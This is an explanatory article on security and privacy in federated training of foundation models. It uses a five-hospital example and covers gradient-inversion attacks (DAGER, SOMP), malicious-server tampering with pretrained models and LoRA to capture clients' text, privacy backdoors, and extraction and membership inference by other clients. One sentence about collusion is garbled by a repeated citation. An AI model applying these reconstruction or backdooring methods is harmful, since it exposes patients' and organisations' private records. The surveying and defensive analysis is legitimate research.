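# Robustness, privacy and intellectual property protection in federated foundation models

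## How large models are trained across organisations, and who could attack

A foundation model is a large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Its developer first trains it on broad, general data, which is called pretraining, and the developer or others then adapt it to particular tasks. Pretraining is expensive. *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretraining LLaMA, a language model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors. Adaptation costs far less, so most organisations start from somebody else's model. The data that would make the model good at their own work, such as patient records, company files or classified research, often can't be moved for legal or contractual reasons.

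Federated learning trains one model on such data without collecting it in one place. Each party that holds data (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. A server combines the updates into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. When the shared model is a foundation model, researchers now call it a federated foundation model. Exchanging updates puts at risk the private data behind them, the behaviour of the shared model, and each party's ownership of the weights and data it contributes.

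Federated training is now in practical use. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes US national laboratories that train language models across their supercomputers. It also describes cloud federations for health research and commercial clients.

In the example used throughout, five hospitals want a language model that reads clinical notes and picks out diagnoses, drugs and test results. A vendor owns a suitable pretrained model and runs the server. The hospitals hold 40,000, 25,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000 notes, and none may show its notes to the vendor or the other hospitals. The vendor would rather not give its model away. The sizes are invented, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, using two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models and research datasets from several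 institutions instead of live hospital systems.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps, which look like this for the hospitals:

1. The server chooses the clients for the round. With only five, it takes them all.
2. The server sends each hospital the current weights, the numbers that define the model, along with a training program.
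3. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes.
4. The hospitals return their updates and the server averages them.
5. The server applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The standard rule for the averaging is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_{t+1}^i$ for the weights that hospital $i$ has reached after its local training in round $t$, $n_i$ for its number of notes, and $n$ for the total. The new shared model is

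$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_{t+1}^i .$$

The largest hospital counts for 40% of the result and the smallest for 5%. The server never sees the notes, so it cannot verify each $n_i$ without an outside check, and a hospital could gain influence by overstating its count. Some versions of the rule weight all clients equally, which would give each hospital 20%.

McMahan and colleagues derived FedAvg from a simpler method, FedSGD, in which each client takes no local steps at all. Hospital $i$ computes one gradient $g_i$ on its notes: a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the model's average error changes as that weight changes. The server then moves the shared model against the weighted average of the gradients,

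$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{n_i}{n}\, g_i ,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The error on all 100,000 notes is itself the weighted average of the five hospitals' errors. The sum is therefore exactly the gradient that a single machine would compute on the pooled notes, and nothing is lost by keeping them apart. The cost is communication, since every training step needs a full exchange with the server.

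FedAvg needs fewer exchanges because each client takes many steps before sending an update. A hospital that goes through its notes $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $E n_i / B$ steps. One pass in batches of 50 means 800 steps at the largest hospital and 100 at the smallest. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the averaged result only approximates pooled training instead of matching it exactly, because after the first local step each hospital computes gradients at its own weights, which drift away from the other hospitals' weights.

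Whether averaging separately trained networks works can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. Clients of a foundation model always share a starting point because they all begin with the vendor's weights.

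The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also changes what a curious server receives. A FedSGD update is a gradient computed at weights the server knows. With FedAvg, the server can subtract the weights it sent from the weights it got back, but the difference is the sum of perhaps hundreds of local training steps. This affects how well gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training text from an update, can work.

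### LoRA: training two small matrices

A model with billions of weights produces very large updates. Kotevska and colleagues estimate that one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 GB (they give this figure for 32-bit numbers, though it matches 16-bit ones), and they found that server memory was the first resource to run short.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way around this for fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They leave each pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and add a product of two thin matrices to it:

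$$W + BA .$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the user picks a small rank $r$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, they hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 16,777,216 in $W$.

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins from the vendor's unchanged model. The gradient for $A$ is also zero at the first step, because $A$ affects the output only through $B$.

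Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the saved result of fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 GB to 35 MB. They used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer. In the medical experiments of Li and colleagues, sending only the LoRA matrices reduced communication by 98.5% compared with sending the whole model. LoRA was designed for efficiency, and a smaller update can still carry information about the notes that produced it. Li and colleagues also tested a version that adds random noise to the matrices for privacy.

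LoRA does not fit neatly with averaging. Suppose two hospitals return $(B_1, A_1)$ and $(B_2, A_2)$. The change the server wants is the average of the two products, $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. If it averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, as a direct use of FedAvg would, it gets

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2),$$

which contains two cross terms that neither hospital trained. Some variants avoid the problem by sharing less. In FedSA-LoRA, which Li and colleagues used for comparison, clients send only $A$ and keep $B$ at home, so each ends up with a slightly different model.

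### A few organisations or millions of phones

The hospitals are an example of cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) reports that there are usually no more than a hundred clients. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or similar devices, and there may be millions of them. The standard example is Google's keyboard, which predicts the next word from what people type.

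Avent and colleagues estimate that a phone system typically picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for a round, that 5% or more of them drop out before the round ends, and that any one phone will probably take part only once. Organisations, by contrast, are known by name, have contracts, are nearly always online, and take part in every round. These differences matter a great deal for security, because one hostile phone among 5,000 has very little weight in a single round, while one hostile hospital among five contributes between 5% and 40% of the average in every round and can adjust its next update after watching how the shared model responds. Contracts help because a hospital has more to lose than an anonymous phone user, but they don't protect against an intruder in the hospital's network.

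Most federated work on foundation models is fine-tuning, in which the parties start from a finished model and adapt it with a modest amount of data. In federated pretraining, the parties would build the model's general abilities together from scratch, training all its weights. Continued pretraining falls between the two, giving a finished model more of its original kind of training on new text. Kotevska and colleagues report that three US nuclear-weapons laboratories (Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos) did this with Llama 3 models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The laboratories first used public research papers published after the models' original training, and later used proprietary data on classified machines. For the hospitals, fine-tuning with LoRA is the realistic choice.

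### When the clients' data differ

Textbook training assumes that every batch of examples is a random draw from the same pool. Federated data almost never is, and researchers call it non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". Avent and colleagues separate several ways in which clients can differ, and the hospitals could show all of them:

- The inputs differ. One hospital writes long discharge summaries and another writes terse notes.
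- The labels differ in frequency. A cancer centre records diagnoses that a children's clinic hardly ever sees.
- The same label goes with different text, because doctors in two places describe the same condition in their own ways.
- The same text gets different labels. One hospital's annotators mark "aspirin 81 mg" as the drug, another's mark only "aspirin".
- The amounts differ, as with 40,000 notes against 5,000.

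The fourth kind is difficult because no single model can satisfy two hospitals that want different answers to the same sentence. Avent and colleagues suggest that each client may then need its own version. They also point out that most experiments with artificial splits imitate only the second kind, unequal label frequencies. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that a defence works on the mixture of differences that real hospitals would bring.

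Real clinical datasets vary in these ways. Of those that Li and colleagues used, one from intensive care had much longer notes than the rest and nearly twice as many drug mentions as another, while a third lacked reference ranges for tests. Federated training still performed well. On the task of linking related items in the intensive-care notes, models trained at a single site scored 0.648 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1, and the federated model scored 0.860. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of federation, because the single-site figure is an average over sites and so includes a model trained on another institution's notes. A model trained on the pooled data is a better comparison. On the easier task of finding the items, pooled training scored 0.856 on the same notes and federated training 0.850. With three sites the gap was wider, with pooled training at 0.840 and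 federated training at 0.803.

Uneven data is also a security problem. An honest hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual update, so the server cannot treat every outlier as an attack.

### What needs protection, and from whom

The first thing to protect is the data, since keeping it private is the reason for federating. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that clients must place some trust in the server, and Avent and colleagues state that the basic method carries no formal privacy guarantee. The second is the model's behaviour, which an attacker can damage by poisoning, that is, by corrupting the training data or the updates. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, or to make it misbehave only on inputs they have chosen.

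Ownership is a less familiar concern, and it matters to both the vendor and the hospitals. The vendor paid for the pretrained weights, and ordinary LoRA needs a copy of them at every hospital. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists theft of the broadcast model among the main risks. The hospitals contributed the notes that make the adapted model valuable, and may later want to prove it. The vendor could keep its weights private by offering the model only as an online service, but clients would then have no parameters to average and would have to share something else, such as prompts (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*). Other ways of keeping weights secret during adaptation have their own drawbacks. If the base model is openly available, like Llama, the question of ownership applies only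 to the adaptation.

Five kinds of attacker threaten these things. The table gives what each one sees and can change when the parties have added no protection.

| Attacker | In the example | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | The vendor runs training correctly but studies what arrives | Every hospital's update in every round, and every version of the shared model | Nothing |
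| Malicious server | The vendor, or an intruder who controls its server | The same | The model it sends out, even to one hospital only; the averaging; the choice of clients |
| Malicious client | One hospital, or an intruder in its network | The shared model in every round, and its own notes | Its own notes, its update and its reported note count |
| User of the finished model | A clinician who types questions into it | The model's answers | Only the questions |
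| Outsider with a stolen copy | A competitor who obtains the weights | All the weights in the copy | The copy, through retraining or attempts to strip marks of ownership, but not the hospitals' model |

The attackers in the first two rows see the same messages, but whether many defences work depends on which of the two they face. For example, a protocol may hide individual updates from a server that follows the rules but fail against one that sends each hospital a specially altered model.

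A malicious client sees more than the table suggests. Each hospital knows its own update and receives the new average, so if it also knows its share $n_i/n$ it can subtract its own part and obtain the combined contribution of the other four. If four hospitals pool what they know, the same subtraction gives them the fifth hospital's weights exactly. Collusion of this sort is why *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025)

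Under the threat model of one protocol for hiding individual updates, dishonest users can collude with one another and with the server.

The distinction between a user and an outsider with a copy is also not sharp. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who partly compromises a device can query the model, while one who fully compromises it can take the weights. One party can also hold several of these roles. A hospital is a client during training and a user afterwards, and an outsider could steal the vendor's weights from the copy the hospital keeps on its own machines.

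## Reconstructing private text from a client's update

Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update, is possible because a hospital calculates each update from its notes. The vendor knows nearly everything else that goes into the calculation: the starting weights, the training program, and the full list of words and word pieces (tokens) that the model can read. If different notes would have produced a different update, the vendor can in principle work out which notes produced the one it received.

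Early attacks, mostly on images, reconstructed a client's data by gradual adjustment. The attacker starts from a random input, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps changing the input until that gradient matches the client's. This suits pixels better than words, because pixels can change by tiny amounts but there is no word halfway between "aspirin" and "insulin". In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on text using ROUGE-1, which scores out of 100 how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. LAMP, one of the better methods, scored 73 on a gradient that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, computed from one short sentence, but 9 with eight sentences at once. Their new attack, also called DAGER, scored 100 in both cases because it replaces gradual adjustment with an exact test for each word.

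### What a gradient contains

A language model turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding. The hidden size $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Stack the embeddings of all $N$ tokens in a batch as the rows of a matrix $X$. A linear layer, the basic component of these models, multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $Y = XW$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error, the chain rule gives the gradient for $W$:

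$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}.$$

Column $j$ of this gradient is $\sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{ij}}\, x_i$, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Each column is therefore a weighted sum of the client's token embeddings.

For example, suppose $d = 3$ and the batch has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the rows of $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Y$ are (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The columns of the weight gradient are then (2, 1, 5), (−1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). In each column, the third number is twice the first plus the second, so all three columns lie in one plane through the origin. The server sees only these columns, but it can compute the plane from them and test whether any token's embedding lies on it. The embeddings of the client's two tokens do, but (1, 1, 0) does not, so the server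 can tell that the client did not use the token with that embedding.

The same reasoning works at full size if the number of tokens $N$ is smaller than $d$ and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Y$ has full rank $N$, meaning that no token's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. The span of the gradient's columns (the set of all their weighted sums) is then exactly the span of the token embeddings. If two tokens had identical rows, only the sum of their embeddings would appear in the gradient, and the server could not separate them. Petrov and colleagues report that full rank holds in practice when the error depends on every token. The attack still misses the last token of each text when a model trains to predict the next word, because that token is used only as an answer and never as an input.

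When $N < d$, an $N$-dimensional span has no volume in the $d$-dimensional space, so an unused token almost never falls in it by chance. Once $N$ reaches $d$, the span can fill the whole space, and then every token in the vocabulary passes the test.

### From tokens to sentences

DAGER needs only an honest-but-curious server. It works on the attention layers, where a model relates tokens to one another, and uses the gradient of the query matrix, one of the linear layers with which each attention layer begins. On models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA it runs as follows:

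1. The server takes the query gradient of the first attention layer and computes a basis for its span, dropping directions that come only from rounding error.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, at every possible position, it computes the embedding and measures its distance from the span. It keeps the tokens that fall below a small threshold.
3. It builds sentences from the surviving tokens. In these models the result at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can take an opening such as "The patient", run it through the first block of the model, and test the result against the gradient of the second attention layer.
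4. If the opening passes, the server tries each surviving token as the next word, and continues until no extension passes.

In one test on GPT-2 with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first check cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones. This stepwise search keeps the computation manageable, but it doesn't work on BERT, an older type of model in which every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. With eight sentences from film reviews, DAGER scored 37 on BERT and 100 on GPT-2.

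The main experiments used three public datasets with sentences of roughly 4 to 27 words. On LLaMA-2 7B with 128 sentences per batch, ROUGE-1 scores were 99.5, 98.2 and 99.7 out of 100, so the paper's headline claim of scores above 99 holds for two of the three datasets at that batch size. On GPT-2, the same batches scored 30.3, 13.7 and 0 because its hidden size is less than a fifth as large. A larger model can therefore expose more text in one gradient. The attack took over two hours per batch of 128 on LLaMA-2, which is practical for a vendor with a few graphics processors.

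### How many tokens fit

DAGER's success depends on the total number of tokens behind a gradient. A batch of 16 clinical notes of 128 tokens each has 2,048 tokens, about half of LLaMA-2 7B's hidden size, so the vendor could expect to recover all 16 notes from a full gradient.

LoRA changes the limit from the hidden size to the rank $r$, because the server gets gradients only for $A$ and $B$. Every input passes through $A$ first, and the gradient for $A$ contains only $r$ weighted sums of embeddings, so $N$ has to be below $r$. With a rank of 16, the same 2,048 tokens are 128 times the rank.

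The table shows whether some example batches stay below each limit.

| Batch | Tokens | GPT-2, full gradient (768) | LLaMA-2 7B, full gradient (4,096) | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence of 12 tokens | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 sentences of 25 tokens | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 notes of 128 tokens | 2,048 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 50 notes of 128 tokens | 6,400 | No | No | No | No |

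Petrov and colleagues used DAGER to reconstruct text from LoRA updates with ROUGE scores of about 95, but at rank 256 and with batches of only four short sentences. They also had to train the model for three epochs first to move LoRA's $B$ matrix away from its initial value of zero. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives 1 to 64 as the usual range for the rank. In that paper's tests on 16-token texts, DAGER's reconstructions became much worse once the rank fell below 16.

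### Separating long texts that share one gradient

Real documents soon exceed these limits even without LoRA. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack designed for this case. It also assumes an honest-but-curious server, which here sees one gradient averaged over a batch of long texts. Unlike DAGER, which accepts or rejects each token, SOMP works in three stages, ranking candidates and selecting among them only at the end.

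The first stage shortlists tokens. Each head in an attention layer has its own slice of the query matrix, so the gradient also splits into slices. SOMP scores a token by how well it fits the slices, whether the fit is consistent across heads, and how many near-zero values it produces when combined with the gradient of another layer. It keeps between 960 and 3,200 tokens, depending on the batch size.

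The second stage builds candidate sentences from the shortlist. It extends many partial sentences in parallel and keeps those that best fit the gradient of the second attention layer. The scoring also rewards fluency and penalizes repetition.

The last stage picks the sentences that explain the update. For each candidate, the server computes the gradient that sentence alone would have produced. It selects the candidate whose gradient aligns best with the observed one, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. It repeats this, refitting the weights each time, until it has as many sentences as the batch contained. This is orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing. The server doesn't know the sentences' true labels, so it uses the same stand-in label for all of them, and Li and Li report that this hardly changes the ranking. They also found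 that removing this stage reduced performance more than removing any other part.

Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, using short sentences from CoLA and SST-2, and film reviews from IMDB cut off at 512 tokens. SOMP's lead over DAGER was largest on the reviews. On GPT-J-6B with 16 reviews per batch, SOMP reached a ROUGE-L of 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words shared, in the same order, by the reconstruction and the original. Sixteen reviews can total 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden size of GPT-J-6B, so DAGER's exact test no longer separates right from wrong tokens. DAGER's typical mistake is to finish one review with words from another. On short sentences the gap was small, with SOMP at 92.6 and DAGER at 87.1 on SST-2.

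For batches of 4 and 8 reviews, both methods' ROUGE-L scores are identical to their scores in the paper's appendix for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, so one of the two labels may be wrong. SOMP's score also rises from 73.5 at batch 8 to 76.4 at batch 16, although a larger batch should be harder. Li and Li say that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, but they show this only with a plotted curve and one example at that size, which is neither a success nor a failure. SOMP's advantage over DAGER on long texts is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact level of recovery is less certain.

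The attack takes little compute. On GPT-2, attacking a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many partial sentences the search kept. The attack also worked in German, Chinese, Italian and French, though it worked less well in Italian and French as batches grew.

Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-2 by adding random noise to gradients from single sentences, which cut ROUGE-1 from 78 at the lowest noise level to 10 at the highest. This was not a test against full differential privacy, because they did not limit the size of each gradient or calculate what guarantee the noise would give.

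### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can send out a model that copies the client's text into the update, so it doesn't have to search for the text. The simplest version uses a single neuron with output $h = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. The server sets $w$ and $b$ so that the neuron is off for nearly all inputs and only one input in a batch is likely to switch it on. For that input, the gradient for $w$ is $g\,x$ and the gradient for $b$ is $g$, where $g = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the client's input.

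This requires the attacker to see the gradient. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that it is enough to tamper with a pretrained model once, before anyone downloads it, and to read the finished weights afterwards. The difficulty is that later training steps would overwrite the captured input. They solved it with a neuron that works only once. Suppose an input $\hat{x}$ switches it on and training takes a step with learning rate $\eta$. For any later input $x$, the value inside the neuron becomes

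$$(w \cdot x + b) - \eta\, g\, (\hat{x} \cdot x + 1).$$

If $g$ is large and positive and the inputs are non-negative, this is below zero for every $x$. The neuron never activates again, so its weights stop changing and $\hat{x}$ stays in them until training ends. The attacker subtracts the original weights from the final ones and divides, as before.

Feng and Tramèr make $g$ large and positive by connecting the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight, so an input that switches the neuron on almost always gets a wrong answer. Correcting that error then switches the neuron off. With $C$ possible answers, this works with probability of about $1 - 1/C$, or 98% for a dataset with 50 categories. When the forced answer happens to be right, the neuron stays on and can ruin the training run. Capturing a whole sentence takes a group of these neurons, one for each position, that all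 switch on for the same sentence.

On BERT, the attack recovered several training questions almost word for word. The altered model was less accurate than a clean one, and the published results include only runs in which training did not break down. The experiments covered only classification, and they trained all the model's weights. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work, and these neurons could not store anything in weights that LoRA keeps frozen. The attack is more relevant to projects that train every weight, such as the continued pretraining at the US weapons laboratories, though nobody has shown it there.

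A weaker attacker, who can only query the finished model, could still use a planted neuron to tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr also found that such a neuron brings the leakage close to the maximum differential privacy allows, so a loose privacy setting gives little protection when the model comes from an untrusted source.

### Getting past the rank limit

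MineGrad applies the same idea to LoRA. The malicious server controls both the frozen model, which it supplies before training, and the LoRA matrices, which it sends in every round. Each LoRA matrix still reveals only $r$ weighted sums. In a normal model the sums from deeper layers are hard to use, because each layer has already mixed the tokens. Sami and colleagues alter the model so that every layer except the last receives the original tokens unmixed, and then recover a few tokens from each layer:

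1. The server replaces the numbers that mark each token's position. Every position gets very large values, around 100, in places of its own, while ordinary word embeddings lie between −1 and 1.
2. It sets the layers to pass their input on unchanged.
3. It sets the LoRA matrices so that each of the $r$ sums is dominated by the token at one chosen position. Another layer covers another $r$ positions.
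4. It makes the last layer average all tokens, so that the model's error depends on each of them, and forces the model to predict one fixed category. The server then knows the size of the error signal.
5. From the client's gradient, it divides out the known factor, subtracts the position values, and reads off the word.

At rank 4, four layers are enough for a text of 16 tokens. If the forced category is correct, the gradient is zero, and the server tries another category in the next round.

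For single texts of 16 tokens, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on most of the models. With several texts in a batch, the server obtains the average of all the words at each position and looks for the vocabulary words most similar to that average. Across five datasets, this recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of tokens with 8 texts per batch and 41.6% to 52.2% with 64. The method identifies the words at each position but does not by itself show which words belong to the same text, so recovering 50% of the tokens reveals less than being able to read half of each document would.

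Sami and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in the medical experiments of Li, Chen and colleagues. Recovery got worse for longer texts, and in one test the attack recovered 79% of the tokens in texts 32 tokens long. Deleting the smallest 99% of gradient values did not hinder the attack, but clipping, a step in differentially private training that caps the gradient's size, stopped it. In their tests, the attack also got past secure aggregation because the server sent the other clients LoRA matrices that produced zero gradients.

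### How far LoRA, large batches and local training protect

LoRA gives real protection against a server that does not modify the model. At rank 16, DAGER's exact test fails on anything longer than a short sentence. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of image models, explains that a LoRA gradient no longer determines a unique input, since distorted or rearranged images can produce the same gradient as the real one. But it also proposes an attack that uses a generative model to choose among the possible inputs. Clinical notes follow templates and use a limited vocabulary, so a language model might fill in much of what the gradient does not determine. Li and Li report no test of SOMP on LoRA. SOMP's last stage compares whole gradients and would not need the rank condition, although the shortlist it depends on might be less accurate.

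Large batches are a weaker defence since SOMP, at least when clients send full gradients. They still reduce how much an attacker recovers, especially from long documents.

Under FedAvg, the variety of a hospital's text protects it much more than the number of local training steps does. DAGER and SOMP both still scored about 95 on GPT-2 after ten passes over the client's data, but in DAGER's test the client had only 16 sentences, which it used in batches of four. That makes 40 steps, all on the same few hundred tokens. Repeating a sentence adds no new embedding at the first layer, so the span stays the same size. The smallest hospital would take only 100 steps in one pass, but on 5,000 different notes. At 128 tokens each, that is 640,000 tokens in one update, far more than these experiments tried. A higher learning rate also lowered DAGER's score, to 84 at the highest rate tested, because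 the second-layer test assumes that the weights barely move during local training.

The vendor usually chooses the rank, the batch size and the number of local steps. Without changing the model's weights, a vendor that wanted to reconstruct the notes could ask for one step on a small batch at a high rank and present this as an ordinary training setting. These settings can protect the notes only if the hospitals set limits on them themselves.

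Several other assumptions favour the attacker. The server must see each hospital's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. These experiments also used public reviews, questions and news items, mostly short, and not clinical notes. However, the failure of one attack is weak evidence that the next will fail. *TIGER* (2026) points out that tests like DAGER's are sensitive to small numerical disturbances, so their failure may understate the risk. An average score can also hide harm to a patient, since a reconstruction with most words wrong may still contain a name and a diagnosis.

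Attacks that alter the model are easier to notice, at least for an organisation. A model modified for MineGrad gives the same answer to everything. Sami and colleagues argue that this could go unnoticed because clients train in the background and the attack needs only one round, which is plausible for phones. A hospital, though, could test the model on a few notes before training and see that it doesn't work. Feng and Tramèr's altered model would pass that test because it still performs reasonably well. In a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference more accurate. They recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone modifies the file. For an openly available model such as Llama, the hospitals could check the vendor's copy against the original developer's checksum.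 If the vendor built the model itself, a matching checksum would only show that the hospitals had received the file the vendor meant to send.

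## What the finished model reveals about its training data

Hiding the hospitals' individual updates from the vendor does not stop the shared model from leaking what it learned from their notes. Every hospital receives a copy of that model, and an attacker only needs to hold or query it. The attacker could be another hospital, a clinician who types questions into the finished system, or a competitor with a stolen copy.

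### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, measure it by splitting a training text into a prefix of $k$ tokens and the text that follows. They give the model the prefix and have it choose the most probable token at every step. If the model reproduces the text that follows, it has memorised that text with $k$ tokens of context. They check the next 50 tokens for an exact match, and also compute BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, because an exact match misses a copy with one word changed.

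Extraction means learning something new from text the model has memorised. For example, a patient's discharge note might open with her name, date of birth and reason for admission, and later record that she has HIV. If a clinician at another hospital knows the opening and types it in, the model could continue with the diagnosis. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a broader definition, from Carlini and colleagues, under which a text is extractable if any prefix makes the model generate it. Tests that prompt with hundreds of tokens of the real note therefore show what a well-informed attacker could get, but few attackers know that much of the note.

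In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or a good guess at it, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A typical test compares the record's probability under the trained model with its probability under the original model. A large rise suggests that the model trained on the record. A positive answer would show that one of the five hospitals had treated the patient. If only HIV clinics had taken part, it would also reveal her diagnosis.

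Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. On a set of 1,000 notes from the training data and 1,000 others, a blunt test that flags 600 of the training notes and 400 of the others is right 60% of the time. A selective test that flags 200 training notes and none of the others is also right 60% of the time, but it exposes 200 patients with near certainty. The blunt test would be almost useless to an insurer screening 100,000 people of whom 100 were patients, because it would flag 60 patients along with 39,960 other people. A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the test flags) at a very low false-positive rate, such as one wrongly flagged record per 1,000 outside the training data. The selective test would score about 20% on this measure, and the blunt one might do no better than chance.

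### What another client can extract

In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues simulated an attack by a dishonest client. They divided the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence, among four clients and trained Llama models for 60 rounds, using each email only once. The attacker gave the model the first 80% of an email and had it generate the rest. In the first ten rounds, between 0.1% and 0.4% of completions were near-verbatim (ROUGE-L above 0.95). In the last ten, the share was 1.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.2% at 3 billion, 1.5% at 8 billion and 2.0% at 13 billion.

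Guo and colleagues also counted phone numbers, email addresses, names, dates and web links by hand in the 30% of completions closest to the originals. After round 60, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 44 of 118 correctly (37%), compared with 14 of 84 after round 3. The 37% rate applies to the worst cases and would be lower for a typical email.

A client receives a new version of the model every round, and Guo and colleagues found a way to exploit this. For each next word, the attacker computes the predictions of the two latest versions and favours words whose probability has just risen. Suppose "HIV" rose from 2% to 6% in the last round while "asthma" stayed at 10%. The attacker multiplies each current probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the rise. If the weights are 7.4 and 1, "HIV" scores 0.44 and "asthma" 0.10, so the model writes "HIV". In the tests, this leaked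 moderately more from the 8-billion-parameter model than an attack that uses one version. The paper's results section gives the increase as 13.4%, but its introduction gives 21.4%.

A similar experiment with LoRA is less convincing than its headline figure. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with five clients on Chinese legal documents. The attacking client took the 50 tokens before each personal detail in its own files and used them as prompts, hoping the model would complete them with details from other clients' files. With 71,006 prompts and 15 attempts at each, Baichuan2-7B produced 2,568 of the 8,870 details that only the victim held, or 29%. The best result, the 56.6% reported in the abstract, took about three million prompts.

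But in the paper's own comparison, the original Baichuan2 produced 2,566 of them before any federated training. Training added 407 details and lost 405, about what one would expect from sampling the same model twice. With Qwen1-8B, training added 682 and lost 518, a net gain of less than 2% of the victim's details. The base models may have seen these public documents in pretraining. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using two models that had not seen Chinese legal documents, which still produced 23% and 26% of the details after one round. That doesn't rule out guessing, which could also explain much of the result, because a detail counts as extracted if any one of a million outputs begins with it, and the details found most often were addresses, birthdays and names.

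### Recovering text from two versions of the model

A fellow client can also turn the shared model into a gradient and invert it. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, assume full fine-tuning in which every client sends one raw gradient and the server takes a plain average. The attacker subtracts the new weights from the old ones and divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient $G$. With $c$ clients, subtracting its own gradient $g$ leaves

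$$R = \frac{cG - g}{c - 1},$$

the average gradient of all the others. In the hospital federation this mixes four hospitals' notes. If each used a batch of 16 notes of 128 tokens, the total would be 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden size of LLaMA-2 7B and too many for DAGER's test.

Shrikanth and colleagues get around that limit by removing sentences as they find them:

1. The attacker lists the words the clients used. In models with separate tables for input and output words, these are the rows of the input table with a non-zero gradient.
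2. It builds candidate sentences from the list, guided by the gradient of the output table and by how natural each continuation sounds.
3. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced. It accepts a candidate only if at least three of its words match the observed gradient at about the same scale, including one near the end of the sentence.
4. It subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients from $R$ and starts again on the remainder, until a pass finds nothing new.

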